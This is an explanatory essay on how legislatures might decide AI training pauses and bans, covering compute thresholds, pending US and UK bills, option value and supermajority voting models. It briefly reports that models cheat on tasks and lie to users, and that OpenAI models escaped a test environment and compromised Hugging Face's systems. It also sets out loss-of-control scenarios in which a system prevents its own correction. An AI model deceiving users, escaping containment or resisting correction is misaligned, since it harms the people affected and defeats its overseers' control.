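# How to Decide on AI Training Pauses and Bans: Binding Votes, Staged Ratification and Rules for Reversal

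## What is being decided, and what cannot be undone

An AI training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers feed a program enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the outputs improve. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some researchers, and some heads of the companies that train models, think a future model could escape human control. Legislators in the United States and Britain have begun to consider whether to pause, cap or permanently ban such runs. Whoever decides needs rules for who votes, how often, by what majority, and how to change course afterwards. These rules matter more here than in most legislation because some of the possible mistakes are permanent, whether the decision is to restrict training or to allow it.

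### Which training runs count

A law has to define which training runs it covers, and most proposals do so by counting arithmetic operations. FLOP is the total number of floating-point operations in a run, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a final S, is the number of operations per second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS as a possible trigger for scrutiny of a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

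Such a threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a run will take before starting it, and an inspector can estimate the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Proposals differ on where to set it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, puts it at 10²⁵, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt, would forbid everything above 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have forbidden its training run but the bill would not have.

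Computation is also only an input to a model's capability. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold becomes looser without a vote. Someone therefore needs the power to revise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. They point out that the European Commission can already change the FLOP thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

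### Pauses, limits and permanent bans

A pause temporarily stops training runs of a stated kind and includes some way to end the stop. A limit is a continuing restriction that regulators can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on computation. A permanent ban is a prohibition with no planned end, even if a legislature can later repeal it. Actual proposals combine these. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the American bill as combining a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity.

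The purest example of a permanent ban is a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the non-profit ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by effect, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it could disable or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It contains no FLOP figure. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system faces up to life in prison, and a company faces a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

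Nobody can test for a system that does not exist yet, so ControlAI's draft mostly regulates what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing capacity would keep registers of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain skills in their models, such as independent hacking and manipulating people. Deliberate work on automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI, would be a separate crime with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. That provision would have an immediate effect, because today's frontier models are already "writing their own internal code", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

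The draft has no expiry date and no condition for lifting the ban, although any later Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary majority. On conviction, a court must order the destruction of the forfeited weights, code and hardware unless investigators need them as evidence, and repeal would not restore what had been destroyed.

Four terms describe how such a decision is made and reversed. A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal. For example, Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a superintelligence ban 7–0 in November 2026, and that the mayor then announced a veto over doubts about enforcement and the monitoring of private digital activity. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. The default is what applies if nobody reaches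 a decision or a renewal fails. Training currently continues by default. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary rule.

### If training goes ahead

In a narrow sense a training run is easy to undo, because the developer can delete the weights. But once a company publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on. DeepSeek-R1 has been released this way, and so has OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A later law could forbid successors to these models, but it could not recover the copies already downloaded. Theft would have the same effect as publication.

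Methods are even harder to recall. Once a technique that halves the computation needed for some level of ability is published, anyone can use it, including people unknown to regulators. The international relations researcher Muhammad Amir gives a small example in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. When the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. Amir concludes that stopping is futile, but the same fact can also support stopping sooner, before more is in circulation.

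Loss of control is the main reason anyone proposes a ban. Scher and colleagues separate it from other dangers of AI, such as war, mass unemployment or engineered diseases, which they think humanity would probably survive. They argue that a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and that nobody can read the resulting weights in any detail. Current methods do not reliably instil the goals that developers intend, and models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long periods. They think that at some level of ability, a system with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it, and people could then no longer make it safe in the ordinary way, by letting it fail and fixing it.

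The evidence for the early steps looks solid. Mondaq recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. So keeping a model unreleased does not guarantee that it stays contained. But people noticed and responded, so the incident is only weak evidence that a worse failure would be beyond repair. The evidence for that last step is mostly opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post that Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes.

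These figures are not measured frequencies, and nobody knows how to convert them into any. The case for stopping does not need them to be precise, because people can lift a halt that turns out to have been a false alarm, while missing a danger of this kind may leave nobody able to vote again.

Some campaigners conclude that a pause is too weak. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that slowing progress towards superintelligence does nothing about the threat it would eventually pose, and that only a worldwide ban does. That follows if nothing useful happens in the extra time, but a slowdown helps if safety research makes progress during it. Supporters of a pause and supporters of a ban disagree mostly about how much it would help.

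### If training stops

About 170,000 people die every day, and voting to end a pause would not bring back those who died during it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to make the most developed case against a long pause. He argues that if superintelligence would cure most diseases and reverse ageing, waiting is also dangerous, and the choice is like a patient's decision about whether to have risky heart surgery.

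The simplest version of the calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone would then still raise average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If success would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to one third.

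Bostrom then asks when to launch instead of whether to. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch came now, and r the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a starting risk of 50%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the answer is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. At 10% a year the best wait is about nine years. At 50% a year it falls to just under four, since the job is soon mostly done. Long waits pay only in the middle of the range, and only when the starting risk is high.

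Later versions of the model add discounting, risk aversion and safety tests. In these versions, the best policy is usually a pause of some months or a few years, after human-level AI exists but before it is widely deployed, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a problem for anyone drafting a rule about training runs, because it implies letting most of them proceed. It also assumes that the finished system stays contained while people examine it, and the Hugging Face incident is some reason to doubt that.

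The model's other weakness is that it counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this, and notes that on a view that includes future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would cite the calculation to support acceleration anyway, and a reply defended it as one component of a fuller view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. These criticisms do not refute the narrower point that a stop also has victims, whose loss cannot be undone.

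A country that stops alone also gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. The United States could resume its training runs after lifting the pause, but it would have lost its head start.

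Resuming training after a pause carries its own danger, which researchers call an overhang. A ban on large runs does not stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. If every year the stock of chips doubles and the computation needed for a given result halves, the first run after a two-year pause could be, in effect, sixteen times as powerful as the last run before it, and society would have had no practice with the models in between.

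A pause may also never end. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another moment. Officials can keep postponing a launch date in the same way, even if each of them is consistent, because new people with their own reasons for delay may hold office by the time the date arrives. The risk depends on who imposes the pause. If a company uses its lead to be more cautious, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can outlast the reasons for it, and is more likely to if it came out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopted it on technical grounds. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become entrenched, because the work could not continue anywhere. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they are risks to design against rather than a forecast.

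All these effects depend on the pause being real. Amir doubts that it could be, even in its most careful form, with agreed triggers and only a few developers to monitor. Each government would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival was doing the same. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and visible plants, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, talent and chips, which are spread across the world economy. Within a year of Washington restricting exports of advanced chips to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

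Supporters of a halt answer that large-scale training is unusually easy to find. It takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues note that these come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors could locate the chips and check how they are being used. The SMIC episode does not fully rebut this, because it shows that a determined state can make chips despite export controls, not that it can run a giant data centre unnoticed. However, as methods improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips and becomes easier to hide, and Scher and colleagues concede that such advances could undermine their scheme. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the technical fixes, such as chips that enforce their own FLOP caps, are not ready for use. If cheating went undetected, the honest country would lose its lead and somebody would build the dangerous system anyway.

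### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open while information is still arriving. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop wild land that could never be restored. A planner who builds whenever the average outcome is positive will build too often, because the average leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better knowledge. Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If waiting a year would show whether there will be enough customers, a factory that would only just pay for itself on average is not yet worth building.

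The same reasoning applies to a training run. Suppose there are two periods and, in invented units, the run has an 80% chance of being safe and yielding a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing harm of 200. Training now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 and never training is worth 0, so "now" should win a vote between the two.

A third option is to wait one period, find out which kind of run it is, and go ahead only if it is safe. The delay shrinks the benefit from 100 to 90, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, compared with 40 for going ahead now. If the decision-makers learned nothing and went ahead anyway, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32. The delay therefore reduces the expected value by 8, and the information adds 40. Waiting is better than going ahead now as long as the chance of learning which kind of run it is exceeds one in five.

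So far we have assumed that only training is irreversible. We now assume that a pause can also become permanent, either through inertia or because the opportunity to resume has passed, and we value a permanent pause at 0.

| Assumptions | Train now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out; the pause can always be lifted | 40 | 72 |
| Nothing comes out; the pause can always be lifted | 40 | 32 |
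| The truth comes out; 50% chance that the pause never lifts | 40 | 36 |
| 50% chance that the truth comes out; 25% chance that the pause never lifts | 40 | 39 |
| As in the third row, but with a harm of 1,000 instead of 200 | −120 | 36 |

When both choices can be irreversible, waiting is no longer the default, and the better choice depends on the numbers. If learning is certain, waiting is better as long as the chance of a permanent pause is below 44%. If there is only a 50% chance of learning, that limit drops to 23%. In the last row, the possible harm is so large (above 400, with these figures) that training now is a bad bet on average. A pause is then better than going ahead, however likely it is to become permanent, because at worst it has the same result as a ban.

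These rows capture the disagreement fairly well. Scher and colleagues argue from something like the last row, and they treat the danger of a permanent pause as secondary. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong matters to people who think training is risky but a good bet on balance. People also disagree about where the information comes from. In the classic examples, it arrives with time. If it comes mainly from building the next system, as Bostrom's case for a late pause suggests, everyone's situation under an early pause is the one in the second row. If researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, the first row is more accurate.

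The whole advantage of 72 over 40 comes from the second decision, so the procedure has to ensure that somebody makes that decision on time, using the new evidence, and can decide either way. A voting rule that makes a pause easy to start and nearly impossible to lift moves the decision to a lower row of the table, and so does one that lets the pause lapse before anyone has looked at the evidence.

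### Bills before Congress and Parliament

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is in committee in both chambers, The Standard reports. Like every pending bill, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has resisted restrictions on the industry. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons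 scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, though Mondaq thought the bill unlikely to get much further without government support. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

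## Deciding by a single binding vote

A single binding vote is one vote by one body or electorate that settles the matter without anyone else's approval. It can be quick. On 4 March 2026, the city council of Monterey Park, California, agreed to ask voters to approve a permanent ban on data centres, the buildings that house the chips for training runs and other computing. In June the voters passed it by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The process took about three months, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

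The result of a single vote is also easy to read. In the Brexit referendum of 23 June 2016, on whether Britain should leave the European Union, 17,410,742 people (51.9%) voted to leave and 16,141,241 (48.1%) to remain, on a turnout of 72.2%, according to European Sources Online's *The EU Referendum, 23 June 2016* (2016). Everyone knew in advance what would count as winning. But the ballot offered only two answers, and there were several ways to leave. The economists Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian later wrote about the impasse that followed in the House of Commons, and proposed ways of voting that could find an option able to beat each of the others head to head. A yes-or-no vote on stopping large training runs would leave similar questions open unless the ballot also set the FLOP threshold and the terms for resuming.

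A single vote also makes clear who is responsible for the decision, at least when elected members cast it. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot measures* (2026) reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, after the commissioners had approved a data centre for Meta. Responsibility for a referendum is harder to assign because the voters who decide it cannot be recalled, although David Cameron, the prime minister who called the Brexit vote, announced his resignation the day after it.

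The main risk is that a single vote measures opinion on a single day. In the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, Leave won by 1.27 million votes, with the support of 37% of an electorate of 46.5 million. A vote in a different month might have produced a different result. The timing mattered more because the two results were not equally easy to revisit. Most people thought that leaving was irreversible for the foreseeable future, perhaps for a generation, whereas a vote to remain would have left the question open.

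### The threshold for an irreversible choice

In *Brexit*, the economists Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) ask whether a symmetric rule such as simple majority suits a choice between a reversible option and an irreversible one. In their model, a large population votes on whether to stay or leave, and votes again each period until it chooses to leave, which is final.

In each period, leaving gives winners a payoff of 1 and losers a payoff of 0, while staying gives everyone ½. The share of winners, p, changes with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis, and someone who would win from leaving in one period may lose from it in the next. Everyone knows p before voting. A payoff in the next period counts d times as much as the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1.

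Consider first a planner who wants the best total for the whole population. If leaving were reversible, the planner would leave whenever p was above ½ and come back whenever it fell below. Because leaving is final, it also destroys the option of deciding later. Let c be the share of winners at which the planner is just willing to leave. At that point the immediate gain from leaving, c − ½, equals the option value of staying. The option pays off in the next period only if p turns out to be below c, and the benefit is then the shortfall, c − p. So

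c − ½ = d × E[max(0, c − p)]

where E stands for the average over all the values that p might take. Now suppose that p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average on the right is then c²/2, so dc² − 2c + 1 = 0, and the solution in the right range is

c = (1 − √(1 − d)) / d

| Weight on the next period (d) | Share of winners needed to leave (c) | Average number of votes until one reaches it |
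|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 11 |

The weight d depends partly on how often people vote. For a planner who discounts the future by 1% a year, d is 0.99 if votes are annual. If votes are held every ten years and moods also last ten years, d is about 0.90 and the threshold drops from 91% to 76%.

Actual voters decide differently from the planner. A winner gains ½ in this period by leaving, and in the uniform example the future advantage of staying is always worth less than that. So all the winners vote to leave, all the losers vote to stay, and under simple majority the country leaves as soon as p reaches 50%. If 51% are winners, leaving raises the average payoff in that period by only 0.01, but with d at 0.9 the population gives up an option that a planner would value at about 0.26. Requiring a supermajority of 76% fixes this without changing how anyone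 votes, because the country then leaves exactly when the planner would.

This result holds only for a polarised electorate, in which the median voter feels more strongly than the average payoff warrants. Moldovanu and Rosar also consider a case in which many people have moderate stakes and are close to indifferent. In that case, simple majority is the best available rule if only 20% of the population is polarised, but a supermajority is better if at least half is.

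### How a majority can rush into a mistake

Simple majority does more damage when leaving is bad on average. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's illustrations, an average of about 43% of people win from leaving. If d is above 0.875, the planner would never leave, regardless of how many people would win in the current period. Even those winners agree that staying forever is better than leaving.

The winners may still vote to leave. If everyone expects the others to keep voting to stay, everyone votes to stay. But if the winners expect the country to leave soon anyway, staying now gains them very little, so they vote to leave and take their benefit while they have it. Since they all reason like this, the country leaves soon. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody has a reason to change their vote given what they expect of the others.

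With d at 0.99, staying forever is worth 50 in total and the hasty outcome about 43.2. This loss of nearly 7 grows without limit as d approaches 1. A higher threshold can prevent the hasty outcome, because it postpones the expected exit and so increases the gain from a vote to stay. In this example, a threshold just above 60% is enough when d is 0.99, but about 79% is needed when d is 0.9, because people who care less about the future are easier to tempt.

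If the example is reversed, so that winners average 57% and leaving is usually right, Moldovanu and Rosar's results imply that even a threshold far above the best one causes a loss of no more than about 1. They conclude that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

A cautious designer might not rely too heavily on that conclusion, because the small loss from a high threshold depends on some unusual voting. When the wait could become very long, some people who would lose by leaving in this period vote to leave anyway, for the sake of later periods. If they voted on their present interests and the threshold was out of reach, the country would never leave, and the loss would be about 7, roughly the same as the loss from haste in the opposite case.

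### Letting either side win for good

In May 2016 Nigel Farage, who led the UK Independence Party and campaigned to leave the EU, said that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business by a long way", but that a two-to-one win would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this remark into a voting rule with two options on the ballot and three possible outcomes. If the threshold is 60%, for example, the country leaves if at least 60% vote to leave and stays permanently if at least 60% vote to stay. Any result in between leads to another vote in the next period.

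In the example where leaving is bad on average, this rule eliminates the hasty outcome for any margin, provided that d is above about 0.92. Under the ordinary rule, a vote to stay only postpones the question. Under the two-sided rule, staying can win outright in any period when the winners are in a minority, so people no longer expect that the country will leave whatever they do. If they care enough about the future, even the winners then vote to stay. The exact supermajority matters much less than before. (In an earlier version, Moldovanu and Rosar, in *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, found that requiring majorities in two consecutive periods also avoids the problem.)

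Where leaving is sometimes right, the two-sided rule can produce the planner's decisions only with the same carefully chosen threshold as before. In the equilibrium that does so, whenever the winners are in a minority, just enough losers vote to leave to hold the result at a tie, so that staying never becomes permanent. A real electorate seems unlikely to manage this. A country might instead settle the question permanently in a year when opinion happened to be lopsided, and regret it later. The rule also works only if a promise to stay for ever is credible.

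A similar British proposal, the UK Parliament petition *EU Referendum Rules triggering a 2nd EU Referendum*, called for another referendum if the winning side got less than 60% on a turnout below 75%. The result met both conditions. The petition collected 4,150,262 signatures, most of them after the vote. According to Science 2.0, its author supported Leave and had written it more than a month before the vote, when Leave looked likely to lose. People's opinions about thresholds tend to depend on who they expect to win, so it is better to set the threshold before anyone knows who that will be.

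*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) also arrives at two-sided margins, using a model in which a planner estimates what the majority wants from votes that come in over time. The best procedure in this model keeps voting open until one side's lead is large enough. The necessary lead is smaller when delay does more harm or when few more votes are likely to arrive.

### When a second vote does harm

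*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) shows that a group may be worse off for having the option to wait, unlike a single decision-maker, who can ignore it.

In the model, a group votes on a project that can run for two periods. In each period the project runs, every member bears a cost, c, and has an even chance of receiving a benefit of 1. Members know whether they would benefit in the current period but not in the next. If the group adopts the project in the first period, it runs for both. If the group declines, it votes again in the second period under the same rule.

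In a large group voting on a bad project, with c at 0.8, a member who benefits now expects 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 over the two periods, so even the beneficiaries would vote no if the vote were final. If there is a second vote by simple majority, the project has about an even chance of passing then, whatever this member does, and she would lose 0.3 on average if it passed. Declining now is therefore worth about −0.15 to her, which is worse than −0.1, so she votes yes to get some benefit from a project that may well pass anyway. If the beneficiaries are in a majority, the group adopts a project that every member expects to make them worse off.

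Members make the opposite mistake with good projects, voting against them. When c is 0.2, a member who does not benefit now expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 over the two periods, so she would vote yes if the vote were final. But waiting for a second vote is worth about 0.15 to her, so she votes no.

A supermajority rule reduces both problems, because a second vote that will probably fail has little influence on the first. If c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best threshold lies between 7/11, or 63.6%, and two thirds, though rounding can move it outside that range in small groups. In a group of five, for example, it is four votes (Messner and Polborn 2008, *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions*). Simple majority would be best if the vote were final, but with the option to wait it does worse than any other rule, including unanimity.

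In any group of more than five, one final vote by simple majority gives a better average result than the procedure with a second vote, even under the best supermajority. This supports a single binding vote, but more for councils and committees than for national electorates, because the difference disappears as the group becomes very large. The advantage also disappears if the two votes can have different thresholds, because requiring a simple majority now and unanimity later does better than one final vote. Messner and Polborn doubt that this would usually be practical, because someone would have to rule on whether a later proposal was new or was the old one under another name. This dispute would come up constantly with AI, because each model differs from the last.

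Otherwise, the case for a supermajority is fairly robust. Even if the group has up to a 50% chance of being able to cancel the project cheaply in the second period, the best threshold is still between about 64% and 75%. It falls towards a simple majority when the same people keep winning, because waiting then reveals less. But Moldovanu and Rosar find that lasting differences can also make a supermajority more useful, because today's winners expect to keep winning and are more tempted to act hastily. Both pairs of economists agree that a simple majority is right if winners and losers never change.

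Messner and Polborn's two-thirds figure comes from a model with only two periods, weighted equally. If the consequences last for decades, as they might with a training run, Moldovanu and Rosar's higher thresholds are more relevant, provided that waiting is safe.

### Which AI decision plays the irreversible part

Allowing a training run is the closest match to leaving if the developer will publish the weights or the finished system could escape control. A regulator that refuses a run this year can still approve it next year. Similarly, keeping a pause corresponds to staying, so the vote to lift it should require the supermajority. If the weights remain secure and the developer can delete them, allowing the run is closer to Messner and Polborn's partly reversible project.

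The supermajority has to apply to the irreversible option, which may not be the one that changes the law. Messner and Polborn cite an estimate by the economist Gordon Tullock that changing the status quo in the United States takes the equivalent of a 60% majority in a single house. Imposing a pause there therefore already takes something like a supermajority, while a training run can go ahead without any vote. Requiring a formal supermajority for AI legislation would make a pause even harder to impose. A legislature that wanted to follow the models would first impose the pause by simple majority, and then require a supermajority to lift it or to approve exceptions.

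Local votes on data centres show why it matters which option is hard to undo. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and supported new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Altogether 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That share would just meet the model's threshold for a d of 0.9 but fall well short of the threshold for 0.99. These measures did not need such majorities, though, because later votes can usually lift the limits. One Kansas measure, for example, bans the most water-intensive data centres for ten years unless voters reverse it sooner, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) reports. Approvals already granted are harder to undo, because state law often protects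 projects that have them. The votes are weak evidence about training runs, because many voters were thinking of electricity bills and water.

A permanent ban counts as the irreversible option in these models only if it is hard to repeal or its effects outlast it. Parliament could repeal the British ban on superintelligence by an ordinary majority, so the models give little reason to require a supermajority to pass it. They do give a reason to require one for making a ban hard to repeal, such as by writing it into a constitution. Campaigners in Ohio hope to add a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to the state constitution in 2027, which would take only a simple majority of voters, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*.

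### When waiting is not safe either

Moldovanu and Rosar's basic model assumes that staying keeps every option open, but a pause may close off some options if it becomes hard to lift or if a rival overtakes whoever paused.

Suppose, in the uniform example, that the pause has a chance h of becoming permanent in each period, and that a permanent pause is as good, on average, as lifting it. The threshold formula still holds, with d × (1 − h) in place of d. For a d of 0.99, a 1% chance per period lowers the threshold for lifting the pause from 91% to 88%, a 10% chance lowers it to 75%, and a 25% chance to 66%. So a fairly modest risk of a permanent pause removes much of the case for a very high threshold. The threshold falls further, and can drop below half, if a permanent pause would be worse than lifting it, and rises if a permanent pause would be better.

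The same reasoning applies when training is under way and the vote is on whether to stop it. Continuing may then become irreversible if a danger is missed, and a large enough risk would justify letting a minority of voters impose a temporary stop. Moldovanu and Rosar note that thresholds below half are typically not politically feasible. Requiring a supermajority for a stop would still be a mistake, unless the stop was itself likely to become permanent.

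A two-sided rule might suit a case where both choices can be final. Approving the run or permanently banning such runs would each require a large majority, and any other result would continue the pause until the next vote. This would at least prevent a 52–48 vote from settling the matter. But a legislature that can repeal its own bans cannot credibly make one permanent, and repeated votes help only if the pause holds between them.

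### When everyone faces the same danger

In both models, the vote shows how many people gain. If 91% vote to leave, it is because 91% are better off leaving, at least for now. A vote on a training run that might escape control is different, because nobody would gain if the run killed everyone, even though some people would profit more than others if it went well. Voters then disagree mainly about how dangerous the run is, which is a question of fact that a large majority can get wrong.

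Suppose again that a safe run brings a benefit of 100 and a dangerous one does harm of 200. A voter who thinks the run is 70% likely to be safe expects a net benefit of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, and so prefers it to no run. If everyone shares this estimate and those are the only two options, the run gets 100% of the vote and passes under any supermajority rule. Yet it still has a 30% chance of causing that harm, and waiting for better evidence might have been the best choice. The share of votes in favour does not show how confident the voters are. It is also poor evidence of safety if they all relied on the same few evaluations, since one error in those would mislead everyone.

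A supermajority can still help by giving a group time to learn. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, study a group whose members all see the same evidence as it arrives. At any moment each member can vote for one of two options or abstain, and the process ends for good when enough vote for the same option. Members differ in how patient they are and in which option they favour. This model is closer to the AI case because either decision is final and the evidence concerns a fact that matters to everyone.

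Under simple majority rule, one extremely impatient member can be enough to make the group decide almost immediately, with little deliberation. That member will settle for an option on almost any evidence. The others see that the group may soon adopt an option they dislike, so they hurry to vote for the one they prefer before the evidence can turn against it. Under a supermajority rule, it takes several very impatient members to cause such a rush. A single very patient member can delay the decision indefinitely only if the rule is unanimity.

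Chan and Suen find that a supermajority rule tends to produce too much deliberation, and that most members prefer simple majority if they differ only in their patience or only in their preferences. In an example where members differ in both, almost everyone except the impatient prefers the supermajority while the evidence is still balanced. An international council voting on training runs would probably resemble that example, because governments differ both in what they want from AI and in how much they fear falling behind. A two-thirds rule could keep one impatient government from rushing the rest, but the extra time would be useful only if somebody was producing new evidence.

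## Ratification in several stages

Under staged ratification, several bodies must each approve a proposal, or one body must approve it more than once. Each extra stage is another chance to catch a mistaken approval, which is the usual argument for staging, but it is also another chance to reject a proposal that should have passed.

### What each extra approval does

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In series, a project goes ahead only if the first reviewer approves it and then the second does. In parallel, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to the other, and one approval is enough. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, it passes with probability p² in series and p(2 − p) in parallel. The second probability is larger for any p between 0 and 1, so the parallel arrangement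 lets through more good projects and more bad ones.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to n reviewers, of whom at least k must approve. A project then passes with probability

h = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

Suppose three bodies vote independently on whether to pause training, and each approves the pause with probability 0.8 if it is warranted and 0.3 if it is not. If all three must agree, a warranted pause passes with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If any one of them can impose the pause, the probabilities are 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If two of the three must agree, they are 0.896 and 0.216. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all unwarranted pauses, but it also blocks almost half of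 the warranted ones, compared with a fifth if there were only one body.

Later stages also add less protection than earlier ones. Requiring a second approval reduces false alarms from 30% to 9% but increases missed dangers from 20% to 36%. Requiring a third removes only 6 more percentage points of false alarms and adds almost 13 points of missed dangers. If warranted and unwarranted proposals are equally common and both errors do equal harm, requiring two approvals out of three is the best of these rules. Requiring more approvals becomes worthwhile if unwarranted proposals are more common or do more harm.

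Unanimity performs badly here because once one body refuses, it ignores the information in the other votes. Suppose a pause is as likely to be warranted as not before anyone votes, and then two bodies approve it and the third refuses. The chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the pause is warranted and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is not, so the odds are about two to one that the pause is warranted, yet under unanimity the single refusal blocks it.

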